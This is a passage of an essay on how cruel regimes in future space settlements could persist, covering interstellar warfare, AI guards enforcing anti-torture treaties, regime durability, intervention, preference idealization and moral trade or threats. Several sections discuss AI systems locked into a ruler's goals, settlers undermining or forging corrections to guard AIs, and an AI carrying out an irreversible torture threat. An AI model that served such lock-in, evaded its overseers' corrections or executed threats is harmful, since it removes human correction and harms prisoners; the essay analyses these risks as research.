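If attack has the advantage, the regime's neighbours can contain it only by threatening to retaliate. This might deter a sadist who wants to go on enjoying himself, but it might fail against fanatics who think dying for their cause would be glorious. The neighbours could never be sure which kind they faced, and they would have a strong reason to strike first.

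An attack that uses few resources is most useful for destruction. Destroying the regime would end the prisoners' suffering by killing them, along with any innocent people who lived under it. Some outsiders might accept that. In his interview, Sandberg imagines a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering and would want to take resources from a neighbour that causes pain. Millidge considers most wars between galaxies irrational because the winner would use more resources than it gained, but a civilization like this would be fighting to prevent suffering, not to gain resources.

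If defence has the advantage, destroying the regime completely could be nearly impossible. Attackers could wreck its planets and solar panels but would miss many of its moving habitats. Korhonen points out that even a few survivors could rebuild. A population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would require growth of about 2%. A digital ruler might recover much sooner from a single hidden copy. If the attackers were 1,000 light years away and their ships travelled at half the speed of light, news of the survivors would take 1,000 years to reach them, and a second fleet would take at least another 2,000 years to arrive.

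The ability to destroy a regime could deter it from attacking others but do nothing for its prisoners. A ruler whose neighbours could kill him has a good reason not to invade them. He has a reason to close his prison only if he believes they would attack him for keeping it open. He may doubt this, since the attack would kill the people they wanted to save. They would also struggle to check whether he had obeyed. From 1,000 light years away, a demand and its answer take 2,000 years, and an image of an empty prison would be 1,000 years old and might be fake.

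A ruler could also use his prisoners as hostages. An ordinary kidnapper threatens to kill his victims, but this threat is weaker when the victims would rather be dead. A retributive ruler might not want to make it, because death would end their punishment. He could more effectively threaten to increase their pain or make more copies of them, and he might have decades of warning of an attack in which to carry out the threat. He could also house his ordinary subjects beside the prison, so that nobody could bomb it without killing them. Rescuers might not know whether the prisoners wanted them to attack, because they would have no way to ask.

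Liberation is the hardest of the three tasks. The rescuers have to slow down, defeat the guards and capture the prison intact before the ruler can move or hide the prisoners. If the prisoners are digital, seizing one computer frees only the copies on it, and the ruler may have sent others elsewhere. Under defence dominance, a rescue from outside would be almost hopeless. The rescuers would have to invade successfully, which Millidge thinks only becomes possible late in a war, after bombardment has ruined the defences. By then, the bombardment would probably have killed many of the prisoners.

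Stopping the regime would still be hard if attackers had the advantage, because the weapons that make attack easy are indiscriminate. A projectile that releases megatons of energy would kill the prisoners along with the guards. Weapons that take control of machines without destroying them are more promising for a rescue. For example, a computer virus might shut down the punishments and lock out the staff, and self-copying robots might occupy the building. A virus could travel at the speed of light as a radio signal, if something in the ruler's system could be made to run it. But Millidge expects security among very advanced civilizations to favour the defender, since modern cryptography already does when the two sides are evenly matched.

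The balance between attack and defence affects how far cruel regimes can spread more than the chance of rescuing their prisoners. If defence has the advantage, cruel rulers can keep what they have but can't take much more. An advantage for attack could let a humane majority destroy a few cruel regimes, but it could also let those regimes destroy or conquer humane settlements. In both cases, the prisoners are unlikely to get out alive unless someone inside the regime can act.

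### Guards that travel with the settlers

The delay would almost disappear if someone who could stop the torture were already in the star system, because they would not have to wait for news or travel there. Before allowing anyone to settle another star, governments could require every ship to carry an AI with orders to prevent torture. The AI would inspect the settlement's computers and control enough of its weapons to carry out those orders.

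Forethought describes how an AI system could enforce a constitution for a very long time. Its makers would store copies of the system in several places and regularly restart the original so it could check whether the working systems still had the same goals. Rival governments could enforce a treaty the same way, as long as each could verify the goals of the other's police and military systems. Such a treaty could ban torture in new settlements.

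Defence dominance would then help the victims. The guard would be established first and would control the system's energy and industry, so an outside conqueror would attack at a great disadvantage. But distance would not protect the guard from the settlers themselves. They would live beside it, so they could attempt a coup without a fleet or fuel for slowing down. They might also make its spare parts, and they would have centuries to look for a weakness.

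A less powerful guard could watch and send reports. It could tell a torture chamber from an ordinary computer, which nobody can do from a distance. A tyrant would want to destroy it or make it send false reports, but if the reports stopped, that would also be a warning. Rescuers would still have to travel to the settlement. If several powers kept rescue ships at bases within five light years of every settlement, ships travelling at half the speed of light could arrive within 15 years of the alarm being sent. These bases would be expensive, and a cruel commander could misuse them.

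Neither kind of guard helps with settlers who refuse to take one. A sect that left secretly would not bring a guard, and a fanatical state might accept a treaty only if it could write the guard's orders for its own territory. The same technology could also make a tyrant's rule permanent. Forethought gives the example of Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the government, police and army with copies of it.

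The guard's orders would be hard to write. They would have to define torture for kinds of minds and societies that nobody has imagined, and a mistake could make the guard ignore terrible suffering or forbid harmless ways of life. A tyrant could try to forge corrections from home, but if the guard accepted no corrections, its mistakes would be permanent. A guard strong enough to overpower any ruler could also rule the settlement, so the settlers' safety would depend on whether its makers had given it the right goals.

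These difficulties make guards an incomplete answer, but guards are still more promising than a rescue fleet because their designers can test them and debate their orders before anyone leaves. After that, a correction would take at least one year to arrive for every light year between home and the settlement. If the settlers left today and went more than 5.5 billion light years, the guards could never send a question home and receive an answer.

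## Whether the regime would last and whether others would intervene

The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century mostly ended or softened within a lifetime. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, from ordinary authoritarian states, which mostly seek obedience. He concludes that totalitarian rule could have lasted much longer than it did, and that its greatest weakness was the choice of the next leader.

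### Death, successors and doubters

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors killed far fewer people. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms soon got out of control. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided collapse by considering only hard-liners for the job. He also thinks Mao could have made his system more durable by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng Xiaoping.

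A tyrant's death doesn't always help. North Korea is still totalitarian after its leadership passed from father to son to grandson. Caplan argues in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, published on Bet On It, that revolutionary dictatorships, which he considers the worst kind, tend to stay bleak until the founding generation dies.

Life extension could keep that generation in power. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be ruling today if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Some rulers have already tried to extend their lives. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, Kim Il-sung received transfusions of young people's blood, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

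A ruler who didn't age could still die by accident or murder. If his chance of dying were one in 1,000 each year, he would have a 50% chance of surviving about 700 years. A digital ruler could last much longer by keeping backups in several places. Even if a restored backup were only a copy of him, the regime would be the same for his prisoners.

Colleagues can also remove a ruler, as Khrushchev's did in 1964. Caplan argues that better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong a regime, because fear already keeps most people quiet. The danger to the regime comes from senior officials who secretly doubt the system, often because they have seen how much better people live elsewhere. A regime can hide the outside world from them, as communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it at little risk to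 themselves.

Technology could weaken this dilemma. Brain scans might identify doubters, and AI officials might never doubt if someone could reliably control what they wanted. Caplan thought a totalitarian regime could safely isolate itself only if no free societies existed anywhere. At technological maturity, a regime could do so even if free societies existed, because there would be no new inventions for it to miss.

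### Revolt, and the test of 1989

Althaus and his co-authors observe that internal protest has not overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies ended Nazi and Khmer Rouge rule, and the governments of North Korea and Iran survive. They also cite Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But the data include only campaigns that had grown large, and the harshest states arrest people long before that point, so the 53% success rate is weak evidence about a protester's chances under Stalin.

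The fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 is weaker evidence that repressive regimes collapse than it appears, because Gorbachev chose not to send in tanks. Strikes, elections and huge crowds brought down the governments of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia within a few months, but Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended the reforms in Prague in 1968. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, Caplan says there was little sign of resistance in the Baltic republics until Gorbachev let the Eastern European states go, and he asks readers to consider how Stalin would have handled Solidarity, the Polish trade union. His argument seems largely right, although Solidarity had about ten million members years before Gorbachev took office.

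Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania was one of the most repressive states in Eastern Europe and had no Soviet troops on its territory. He ordered his forces to fire on protesters in Timișoara, but within a week the army changed sides, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. Protest can therefore overthrow even a very harsh ruler, but Ceaușescu fell because his soldiers stopped obeying him, and robots that took orders only from him would have kept shooting.

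A future ruler might not need to frighten his subjects. Forethought suggests that a dictator with advanced AI could design most new beings so that the population sincerely supported him. Digital prisoners could not revolt even if they wanted to, because whoever runs the computer can pause them or restore an earlier version.

### Poverty, invasion and staying in power

Economic failure threatens tyrants less than it seems to. Caplan points out that communist rule in Russia and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty threatens a regime mainly by making officials want reform or by leaving the country too weak to defend itself. A ruler whose machines did all the work could ignore his subjects' poverty more easily than Stalin could.

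Of the five things that have ended tyrannies, a ruler can do least about invasion through his own government. Life extension postpones his death, obedient machines protect him from revolts and most coups, and automation makes poverty less dangerous to him. Distance might protect him from invasion, although that depends on the disputed balance between attack and defence.

A regime could build up its protections gradually. Forethought describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. Each step could fail. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each of ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting through all ten, a total of 10,230 years.

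### Air, energy and exits

A settler on Mars who hates the government can't leave on foot, because there is no breathable air outside. Whoever controls the oxygen plant and the ships decides who can live there and who can leave. In *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty*, Cockell (2008), an astrobiologist, argues that settlements in lethal surroundings will need more regulation than anywhere on Earth, and that people's dependence on each other will give the authorities powerful ways to control them. He thinks the laws needed to protect freedom might themselves become a kind of despotism. His later *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that great distances encourage settlements to isolate themselves and become self-sufficient.

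A regime is also more likely to last if people cannot leave. In 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, and their departure helped bring down a government that had built a wall to keep them in. In a settlement around another star, distance would keep people from leaving even without a wall.

Cockell (2022) considers centralized power in space settlements inevitable, since anarchy would be disastrous in a place that can kill people instantly. But his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, as America Reads (2022) summarizes it, also argues that settlers could build free societies on an adapted form of classical liberalism. One of his practical proposals is freedom engineering. Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space* explains that designers would avoid relying on a single oxygen plant that a despot could use to control everyone.

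Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) suggests giving every habitat its own version of MOXIE, a NASA device that makes oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the Martian atmosphere. The device would be no use on the Moon, and a would-be tyrant could still control the supply of the zirconium catalyst it needs. Engineers would want spare oxygen machines for safety anyway, so this protection against tyranny might cost little extra.

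Such designs help against a later usurper but not against founders who want control, because the founders decide where the oxygen comes from. Even so, a tyrant who lives in the habitat breathes the same air as everyone else, so a few desperate engineers could kill him through the air supply, though they would probably kill their neighbours too. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* recommends studying space settlements through the record of real governments. Sea captains are perhaps the nearest historical parallel. They had great power over people who couldn't leave, but they faced mutinies because they couldn't sail without a crew. A digital ruler with robot staff wouldn't depend on breathable air or a human crew.

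Digital subjects depend on a computer as biological settlers depend on an air supply. The computer's operator can stop them, copy them or change their memories, and they can leave only if the operator sends them elsewhere, which is more control than any prison governor has ever had. A digital version of freedom engineering would let each person own the hardware they run on, but a cruel ruler would not allow his prisoners to do so.

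### Whether outsiders would intervene

Other governments have known about North Korea's cruelty for decades and have not used force to stop it. In 2014 a United Nations commission found that the state was committing crimes against humanity, including in its prison camps. A war to free the prisoners would be enormously expensive, and North Korea could kill huge numbers of people in Seoul with artillery, even without nuclear weapons. China, its ally, fears that a collapse might send refugees to the border and bring American troops close to it. Most governments also accept a rule against invading other countries, even those that treat their own people very badly.

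All these reasons not to intervene could apply between star systems. The ruler might be able to destroy a neighbouring planet, and a rival of the humane powers might protect him because he is useful to it. Potential rescuers might also have no contact with his victims and care even less about them than people now care about North Koreans.

Even invasions that end atrocities often have other motives. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 largely because the Khmer Rouge kept attacking Vietnamese villages. Many governments condemned the invasion. China and the United States, which both opposed Vietnam's Soviet ally, helped the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years. A ruler who tortured his own prisoners but never attacked his neighbours would give them less reason to intervene than Pol Pot gave Vietnam.

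One good reason to leave other powers alone is that, without a rule against interference, any state that wanted a neighbour's territory could claim to be rescuing people there. Hitler said in 1938 that he was protecting ethnic Germans in Czechoslovakia, and Vladimir Putin justified the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 partly with a false claim of genocide. A zealot might make such a claim sincerely, believing that a tolerant society is leading its children to hell. Althaus and his co-authors fear fanatics, but warn that insisting on removing them whatever the consequences would itself risk conflict.

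But if everyone obeyed the same rule of non-interference, a ruler who stayed within his borders could torture people for as long as he liked. On Earth, tyrannies have often done less damage because the tyrant's aggression provoked others to intervene or a successor made reforms. If technology keeps the same ruler in power for thousands of years, non-interference would allow much more suffering.

A compromise would allow intervention only against torture on a very large scale, and only with strong evidence and the approval of many powers. Governments agreed to something similar in 2005, when they accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and other atrocities, by force if the UN Security Council approved. In 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and the intervening states helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China objected that this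 went beyond protecting civilians, and later blocked action against the Syrian government. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and North Korea cited his fate as a reason to keep its own.

Libya suggests that a narrow permission to intervene is hard to keep narrow, and that each intervention gives other tyrants a reason to arm. Still, an absolute ban is difficult to defend if it means leaving billions of people in torment for thousands of years. A narrow permission seems better, provided that the powers judging an accusation wouldn't gain the territory.

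Current space law gives home governments another possible justification for intervening. Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space. But the treaty makes states responsible for their private citizens' activities there, and they keep jurisdiction over the people and objects they launch. A government that stopped torture in a settlement it had authorized could therefore say it was enforcing its own law.

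The Outer Space Treaty would be little help in practice. Settlers could declare independence, and on a strict reading the treaty forbids carrying any weapons beyond Earth orbit, so anyone coming to rescue a regime's victims would have to arrive unarmed. A federation might work better, since its members could agree in advance which abuses would justify intervention. Ian Crawford argues for interplanetary federalism in a chapter of Cockell's collection *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond the Earth*.

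### Whether outsiders would know

Outsiders know about North Korea's camps from satellite photographs and from prisoners who escaped. A prison inside a computer has no fences or graves to photograph, and a digital prisoner can't physically escape. Outsiders would have to rely on inspectors or on an insider willing to talk.

The Outer Space Treaty lets states inspect each other's installations if they give reasonable notice and accept inspections in return. Haqq-Misra points out that the treaty refers to visits, and that sending a representative to another star may be infeasible. The required notice would also give the ruler time to move or pause his prisoners.

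Inspectors who did arrive could compare the power the computers used with the work the ruler declared, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. But even a very small discrepancy could be enough power to run a very large prison. One millionth of the Sun's output could run about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ minds at 20 watts each, more than two billion for every person now alive.

The inspectors could also try to read the programs, but the ruler might encrypt them. Cryptographers already know how to compute with data that stays encrypted throughout, although their methods are still far slower than ordinary computing. Even an inspector who could read everything might not be able to tell which programs were suffering.

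Some regimes would not hide their cruelty. The Nazis tried to keep their death camps secret, but Islamic State filmed its fighters burning captives alive and distributed the films. A retributivist who is proud of doing justice might tell the rest of the galaxy about his prison, particularly if he wanted to frighten others he considered sinners. A sadist who wanted only to enjoy himself would have more reason to keep his prison secret.

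Hidden crimes also make false accusations easier. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over banned weapons that turned out not to exist. If torture on a computer leaves no trace outside it, an innocent settlement might be unable to prove that it isn't torturing anyone, and a power that wanted a war could treat the lack of proof as evidence of guilt. Inspectors living in every settlement from the start would reduce the risk of both hidden torture and false accusations, because they would have a long record of normal activity to compare with any accusation.

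### Whether the cruelty would fade

A regime that nobody outside can stop might still lose interest in its prisoners. No government has kept the same aims for even a few thousand years. People die, texts change as scribes copy them, and each generation reinterprets what it inherits.

Computers could nearly eliminate copying errors. Suppose the AI that runs the prison takes up 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping each year. A single copy would collect about a million errors a year. If machines compared three copies every year and corrected each bit by majority vote, an error would survive only if at least two copies had the same bit wrong, which would happen about once in 330 years. With five copies, at least three would need to have the same bit wrong, which would happen about once in 100 billion years.

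These numbers are invented, and they assume that the copies fail independently. A saboteur or a fault in the comparison program could change all five at once. 80,000 Hours mentions digital error correction as one way to keep an AI's goals constant. It would probably prevent random decay, but it would not settle what the goals mean in new circumstances. For example, an AI ordered to punish traitors would have to decide whether an ally's digital descendants count as traitors. Forethought proposes restarting the original AI and asking it, but the original would know only what the current system told it about the intervening thousands of years.

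Factions are harder to prevent. In his commentary on Orwell, Caplan argues that Orwell greatly underrated conflict within the ruling party. Caplan would expect such conflict to destabilize most totalitarian regimes. Forethought imagines a Stalin who fills the government with copies of himself, but that government might be extremely unstable, because each copy would want supreme power, know that the others wanted it too, and have no scruples about killing them. Obedient AI systems with no ambitions of their own would be much safer for the ruler.

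Distance also weakens the ruler's hold on his own territory, because a faraway governor could ignore an order for many centuries before the ruler could respond. Cruel empires should therefore break up more easily than single systems, unless the same incorruptible AI governs every province. A breakaway province might free its prisoners, but its new ruler might be worse.

Zeal also tends to fade. Caplan observes that the founders of totalitarian movements are usually sincere, but over time their parties care less about remaking human nature and more about keeping power. Officials who no longer believed that the prisoners deserved to suffer might let them go. Or they might leave the machines running, because the prison uses almost no resources and closing it would mean admitting a terrible crime.

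A ruler who expected his zeal to fade could try to prevent it. Forethought suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a religious zealot might choose to make his faith unshakeable. If he also made himself want to keep it that way, he would never have a reason to reverse the change. This could appeal to a fanatic, who already regards doubt as a sin, but a sadist who might get bored has less reason to make himself enjoy the same cruelty forever.

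The available estimates suggest permanent tyranny is unlikely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government lasting at least a thousand years. Both estimates concern a regime that dominates much or all of humanity, but a ruler with one star system would have far less to conquer.

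Even if nearly all cruel regimes decay, the exceptions could cause most of the suffering. Suppose there are 100 equally large prisons, and 99 of them belong to regimes with a 1% chance of ending each year. Those 99 would last 100 years each on average, or 9,900 years in total. If the last prison belongs to a regime that has locked in its values and has a one in a million chance of ending each year, it would last a million years on average and account for about 99% of all the years of torture.

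## Whether reflection or bargaining would remove the aim

A ruler whom nobody can overthrow might still choose to close his prison, which would free the prisoners without a war. He might learn something that changed his mind, or other powers might offer him something he wanted more.

### Working out what someone would want

Preference idealization means working out what someone would want if they were better informed and more reflective, and acting on that instead of what they ask for now. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so a helper who knew this would not be helping Fred by giving him box A.

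Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do something similar for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed with each other. He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

The part about the people we wish we were matters most for cruelty. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's deeper wishes don't include killing Steve.

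A sadist who regrets his sadism resembles Fred. An AI that served his idealized wishes would help him lose the urge instead of building a prison for his victims. But some sadists see empathy as a weakness and may wish they had less of it.

Fanatics are more likely than sadists to endorse their aims. Althaus and his co-authors point out that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and zealous, not more open-minded. If so, becoming more like the person he wishes to be would make him more dangerous.

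Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection against this because the AI would consult everyone. He suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although later in the paper he doubted that this rule belonged in the initial design. In the survey on eternal punishment, at most about a quarter of respondents in any country consistently wanted to create a hell. If the rest of humanity strongly objected, an AI following this rule would not build one. But a ruler who controls his settlement's AI doesn't have to consult humanity. He could tell the AI to idealize only his own wishes, or simply to obey him.

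### The terrorists and the theocrat

Yudkowsky considered what would happen if terrorists built a superintelligence. He suggested that anyone wise enough to make it reliably serve their purposes might also be humble enough not to give it a fixed list of commandments. They might instead have it work from their deepest moral principles and include the whole world in the process, which could remove much of their fanaticism.

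Althaus and his co-authors reply that terrorists could steal or adapt a system that wiser people had built. This seems right, and applies even more strongly to the ruler of a distant settlement. He would probably inherit AI that other people had designed centuries earlier, and could use it without understanding the philosophy behind it.

Althaus and his co-authors give the example of a theocratic leader who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. An honest AI would have to tell him that his beliefs were false and his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, but nothing he has done suggests that he would want to know. They think he wants vindication more than truth, so an AI that served him might change the world to fit his beliefs.

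This example mixes up what would be good for the leader with what he would want if he knew more. Learning the truth would be agony for him, but idealization doesn't require anyone to tell him. The AI only has to predict what a well-informed version of him would choose, and that version might want to free the prisoners.

More seriously, he might reject the procedure. Yudkowsky's definition requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. A man who considers doubt a sin could want the AI to ignore any evidence against his scripture, and his idealized self would then keep the beliefs that idealization was supposed to test.

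Joe Carlsmith discusses a general form of this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The many ways to idealize a person's values can give different answers, and perhaps nothing makes one way the correct one. For example, an AI could predict what the theocrat would want after studying history for 1,000 years, or after praying for 1,000 years. If his present attitudes determine which method is right, he can choose prayer. If someone else chooses the method, the AI no longer serves only his wishes, and he has a reason to refuse to use it.

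A fanatic might agree to a neutral test if others presented it as a chance to prove himself right. Althaus and his co-authors suggest telling him that if his beliefs are true, more knowledge can only confirm them. Someone who is completely certain should expect to pass. But fanatics are good at explaining away contrary evidence, and a religious fanatic might consider the test an insult to God.

People who aren't fanatics might also ignore what reflection would tell them. *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that many people today would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or see their more reflective selves as alien. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. The paper compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian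 priest in 2500 BCE.

Surveys also suggest that many people put religion above scientific evidence. Althaus and his co-authors cite one in which 30% of Americans said they would follow their religion when it conflicted with science. In another, over half of Iranians and over 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. Most of these people presumably don't want to torture anyone, and many may never have faced a conflict that mattered to them. But we can't assume that a future ruler would give up a religious belief when the evidence contradicted it.

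### What a retributivist would have to learn

Information is more likely to change a retributivist's aim than a sadist's. A sadist's enjoyment depends on few beliefs about the world, apart from the belief that his victims are really in pain. A retributivist may have to believe several things before he thinks that a particular prisoner should suffer:

- The prisoner did what the ruler thinks he did.
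- The act was as harmful as the ruler thinks. If a heretic's crime was to lead other people to hell, and there is no hell, he did not do that harm.
- For a religious retributivist, God exists and wants the ruler to carry out the punishment.
- The prisoner had enough control over his actions to be responsible for them.
- The prisoner is the person who committed the crime and not a copy who remembers it.

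Which prisoners a ruler would free depends on which of his beliefs is corrected. Proof that one prisoner was innocent would free that prisoner, while a ruler who lost his religious faith might release the heretics but keep the murderers imprisoned.

Some of these questions are partly philosophical, so facts alone may not settle them. Many philosophers think a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes made it inevitable, as long as he acted on his own desires and nobody forced him. A ruler who agreed could learn everything about his prisoners' brains and still hold the prisoners responsible.

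He could also know every relevant fact and still believe that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that reflection would bring people to the same moral views. If there is no objective moral truth, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions, because they also have to decide how much weight to give those intuitions over a simpler theory. If there is one, some people might learn it without acting on it, or avoid learning it because it would oblige them to change.

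These doubts matter less here than in their essay, which asks whether people would converge on views precise enough to produce a nearly ideal future. Freeing the prisoners requires much less agreement. Utilitarians, most religious believers and ordinary retributivists disagree about the best future, but nearly all of them would condemn endless torture for heresy. A ruler could therefore adopt any of many moral views and still close the prison.

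### Buying the prisoners' freedom

If the ruler can't be persuaded, outsiders could try to bargain with him. Moral trade is an exchange in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them, so that both gain by their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, both think the world has improved.

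Suppose a ruler values a system that he uses for cruelty as much as three ordinary systems, and outsiders would give up as many as four ordinary systems to take it over and free the prisoners. Any price between three and four systems would benefit both sides. If the price were three systems and half the energy output of a fourth, each side would gain the equivalent of half a system by its own valuation. If the ruler kept the system and only closed the prison, the price could be one system lower.

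Such trades could be feasible if cruel systems were rare. In the imaginary galaxy with 10,000 hellish systems and ten billion normal ones, buying all the hellish systems at this rate would take 35,000 normal systems, less than 0.001% of the normal total. If cruel rulers held 1% of a galaxy and used all of it for prisons, buying them out would take about 3.5% of everyone else's territory. But if they valued each prison system as much as 100 ordinary ones, the other 99% of the galaxy would not be enough to buy them all.

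People who can afford to pay may still choose not to. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. A similar share would easily cover the prices above, if donors chose to spend it on freeing strangers. But each government would prefer that another one pay, since the prisoners would go free either way.

Some bargains would require little sacrifice from either side because the same resources could satisfy both sets of values, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call resource-compatible. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members are both happy and wise. A sadist who cared only about what he saw might accept convincing images of torture, which would harm nobody. Retributivism is harder to combine with concern for the prisoners, because nobody can both punish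 and spare the same person.

Trade is still possible when values are incompatible, provided the ruler also wants something else. He might give up his prison for land on which to settle his followers. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups would gain much from trade if each would always prefer more resources for its own very particular purposes. A prison is a more promising case because outsiders think it is terrible, not just a waste of resources. They therefore have a reason to trade for its closure even if the ruler then uses the system for something they consider worthless.

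### What could spoil the bargain

An offer of three and a half systems would not persuade a ruler who holds punishment sacred and thinks it is wrong to trade justice for anything. If two sides hold the same thing sacred, as many Israelis and Palestinians do with Jerusalem, there may be no division that both would accept. A ruler who puts punishment before everything else would accept only more punishment in return, which the outsiders would refuse to provide.

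Offering money can also make matters worse. Ginges and colleagues (2007) studied Israeli settlers and Palestinians who regarded parts of their conflict as sacred. Adding a material reward to a proposed compromise increased their support for violence against it, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced that support. Outsiders might therefore do better to condemn the prisoners' crimes publicly than to offer the ruler stars. That could satisfy a retributivist who mainly wanted others to recognize a murderer's guilt, but if the crime were heresy, humane outsiders could not sincerely condemn it.

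A ruler who was willing to bargain might have followers who were not. Religious extremists killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981 and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin of Israel in 1995, largely because both men had compromised with the other side. Obedient machines could protect a future ruler from such followers, but he might already have given the machines permanent orders to punish him if he ever showed mercy.

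Even if everyone agreed on terms, distance and hidden copies would make it hard to check that the ruler had freed his prisoners. He could also build new prisons in the systems he received in exchange. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics' promises are less believable than their threats. If a ruler thinks you deserve to be tortured, you have good reason to doubt his promises to you.

Giving a hostile ruler territory could also make him more dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. If outsiders gave a hostile ruler several star systems, he might likewise use them to demand more.

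MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, so the parties would not need to trust each other. For this to work, an AI that both sides trusted would have to inspect all of the ruler's computers and control enough of them to stop him from cheating. An egoist might accept this if paid enough, but a fanatic would see it as letting unbelievers' machines govern his territory. Outsiders could instead pay the ruler in instalments and station inspectors in the system, but each instalment would have to be worth more to him than resuming the punishments.

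Trading with sadists to prevent cruelty also rewards people for wanting to be cruel or pretending to. Suppose an egoist has one ordinary system and no wish to hurt anyone. If he convinces outsiders that he is about to build a prison there, he can trade it for three and a half systems, a gain of two and a half. If ten real sadists and 90 pretenders did this, the outsiders would give up 350 systems instead of 35.

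Something like this happened in Sudan in the 1990s, when Christian charities paid to free thousands of enslaved people. Critics, including UNICEF, said the payments could encourage more slave raids, and journalists later reported that some of the people the charities paid for had never been slaves.

If outsiders could read minds well enough to expose pretenders, an ambitious egoist might turn himself into a real sadist to get paid. This would be worse than pretending, because he would still want to be cruel if the negotiations failed. Outsiders could remove the incentive by refusing to pay anyone who acquired cruel tastes after a certain date, but that would leave the victims of every later sadist in prison.

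### Threats without sadism

Someone with no desire for others to suffer can still threaten to cause suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice is indifferent to them. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Unlike the trade over recycling and litter, this threat leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

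A sadist would run his prison even if nobody objected, but Alice has a reason to hurt animals only because Bob minds. Outsiders should therefore respond to the two differently. If everyone knew that Bob would never give in, Alice would have no reason to threaten him. If outsiders refused to trade with a sadist, he would still hurt his victims. But outsiders might not be able to tell the two apart, since a threatener could claim to be a sadist to make his demand look like an offer to trade. Secrecy is one clue that an actor is a sadist, because a threat works only if its target knows about it, while a sadist may prefer to hide his victims.

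Someone who carries out a threat could cause the same suffering as a sadist. Suppose Alice orders an AI to torture prisoners unless Bob pays, and makes the order irreversible so that Bob will believe it. Bob has already irrevocably committed to never giving in to threats. If they live around different stars, each might learn of the other's commitment too late. The AI would then torture the prisoners, although neither Alice nor Bob wanted this.

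Threats also weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that cruelty would stay small, which is that a sadist may not care about victims he will never see. Someone making a threat chooses whatever the target most wants to prevent. If the target cares about the total amount of suffering, the threatener has a reason to threaten as much of it as he can. Someone with no cruel wishes could therefore cause suffering on a larger scale than most sadists would care about.

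MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, threats carried out with a small fraction of the universe's resources could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their argument, adds that the future could even be "worse than nothing". Even if nobody carried out a threat, the people who cared most about others could lose most of their resources to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they haven't studied threats in depth, and say that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of threats could encourage people to make them.

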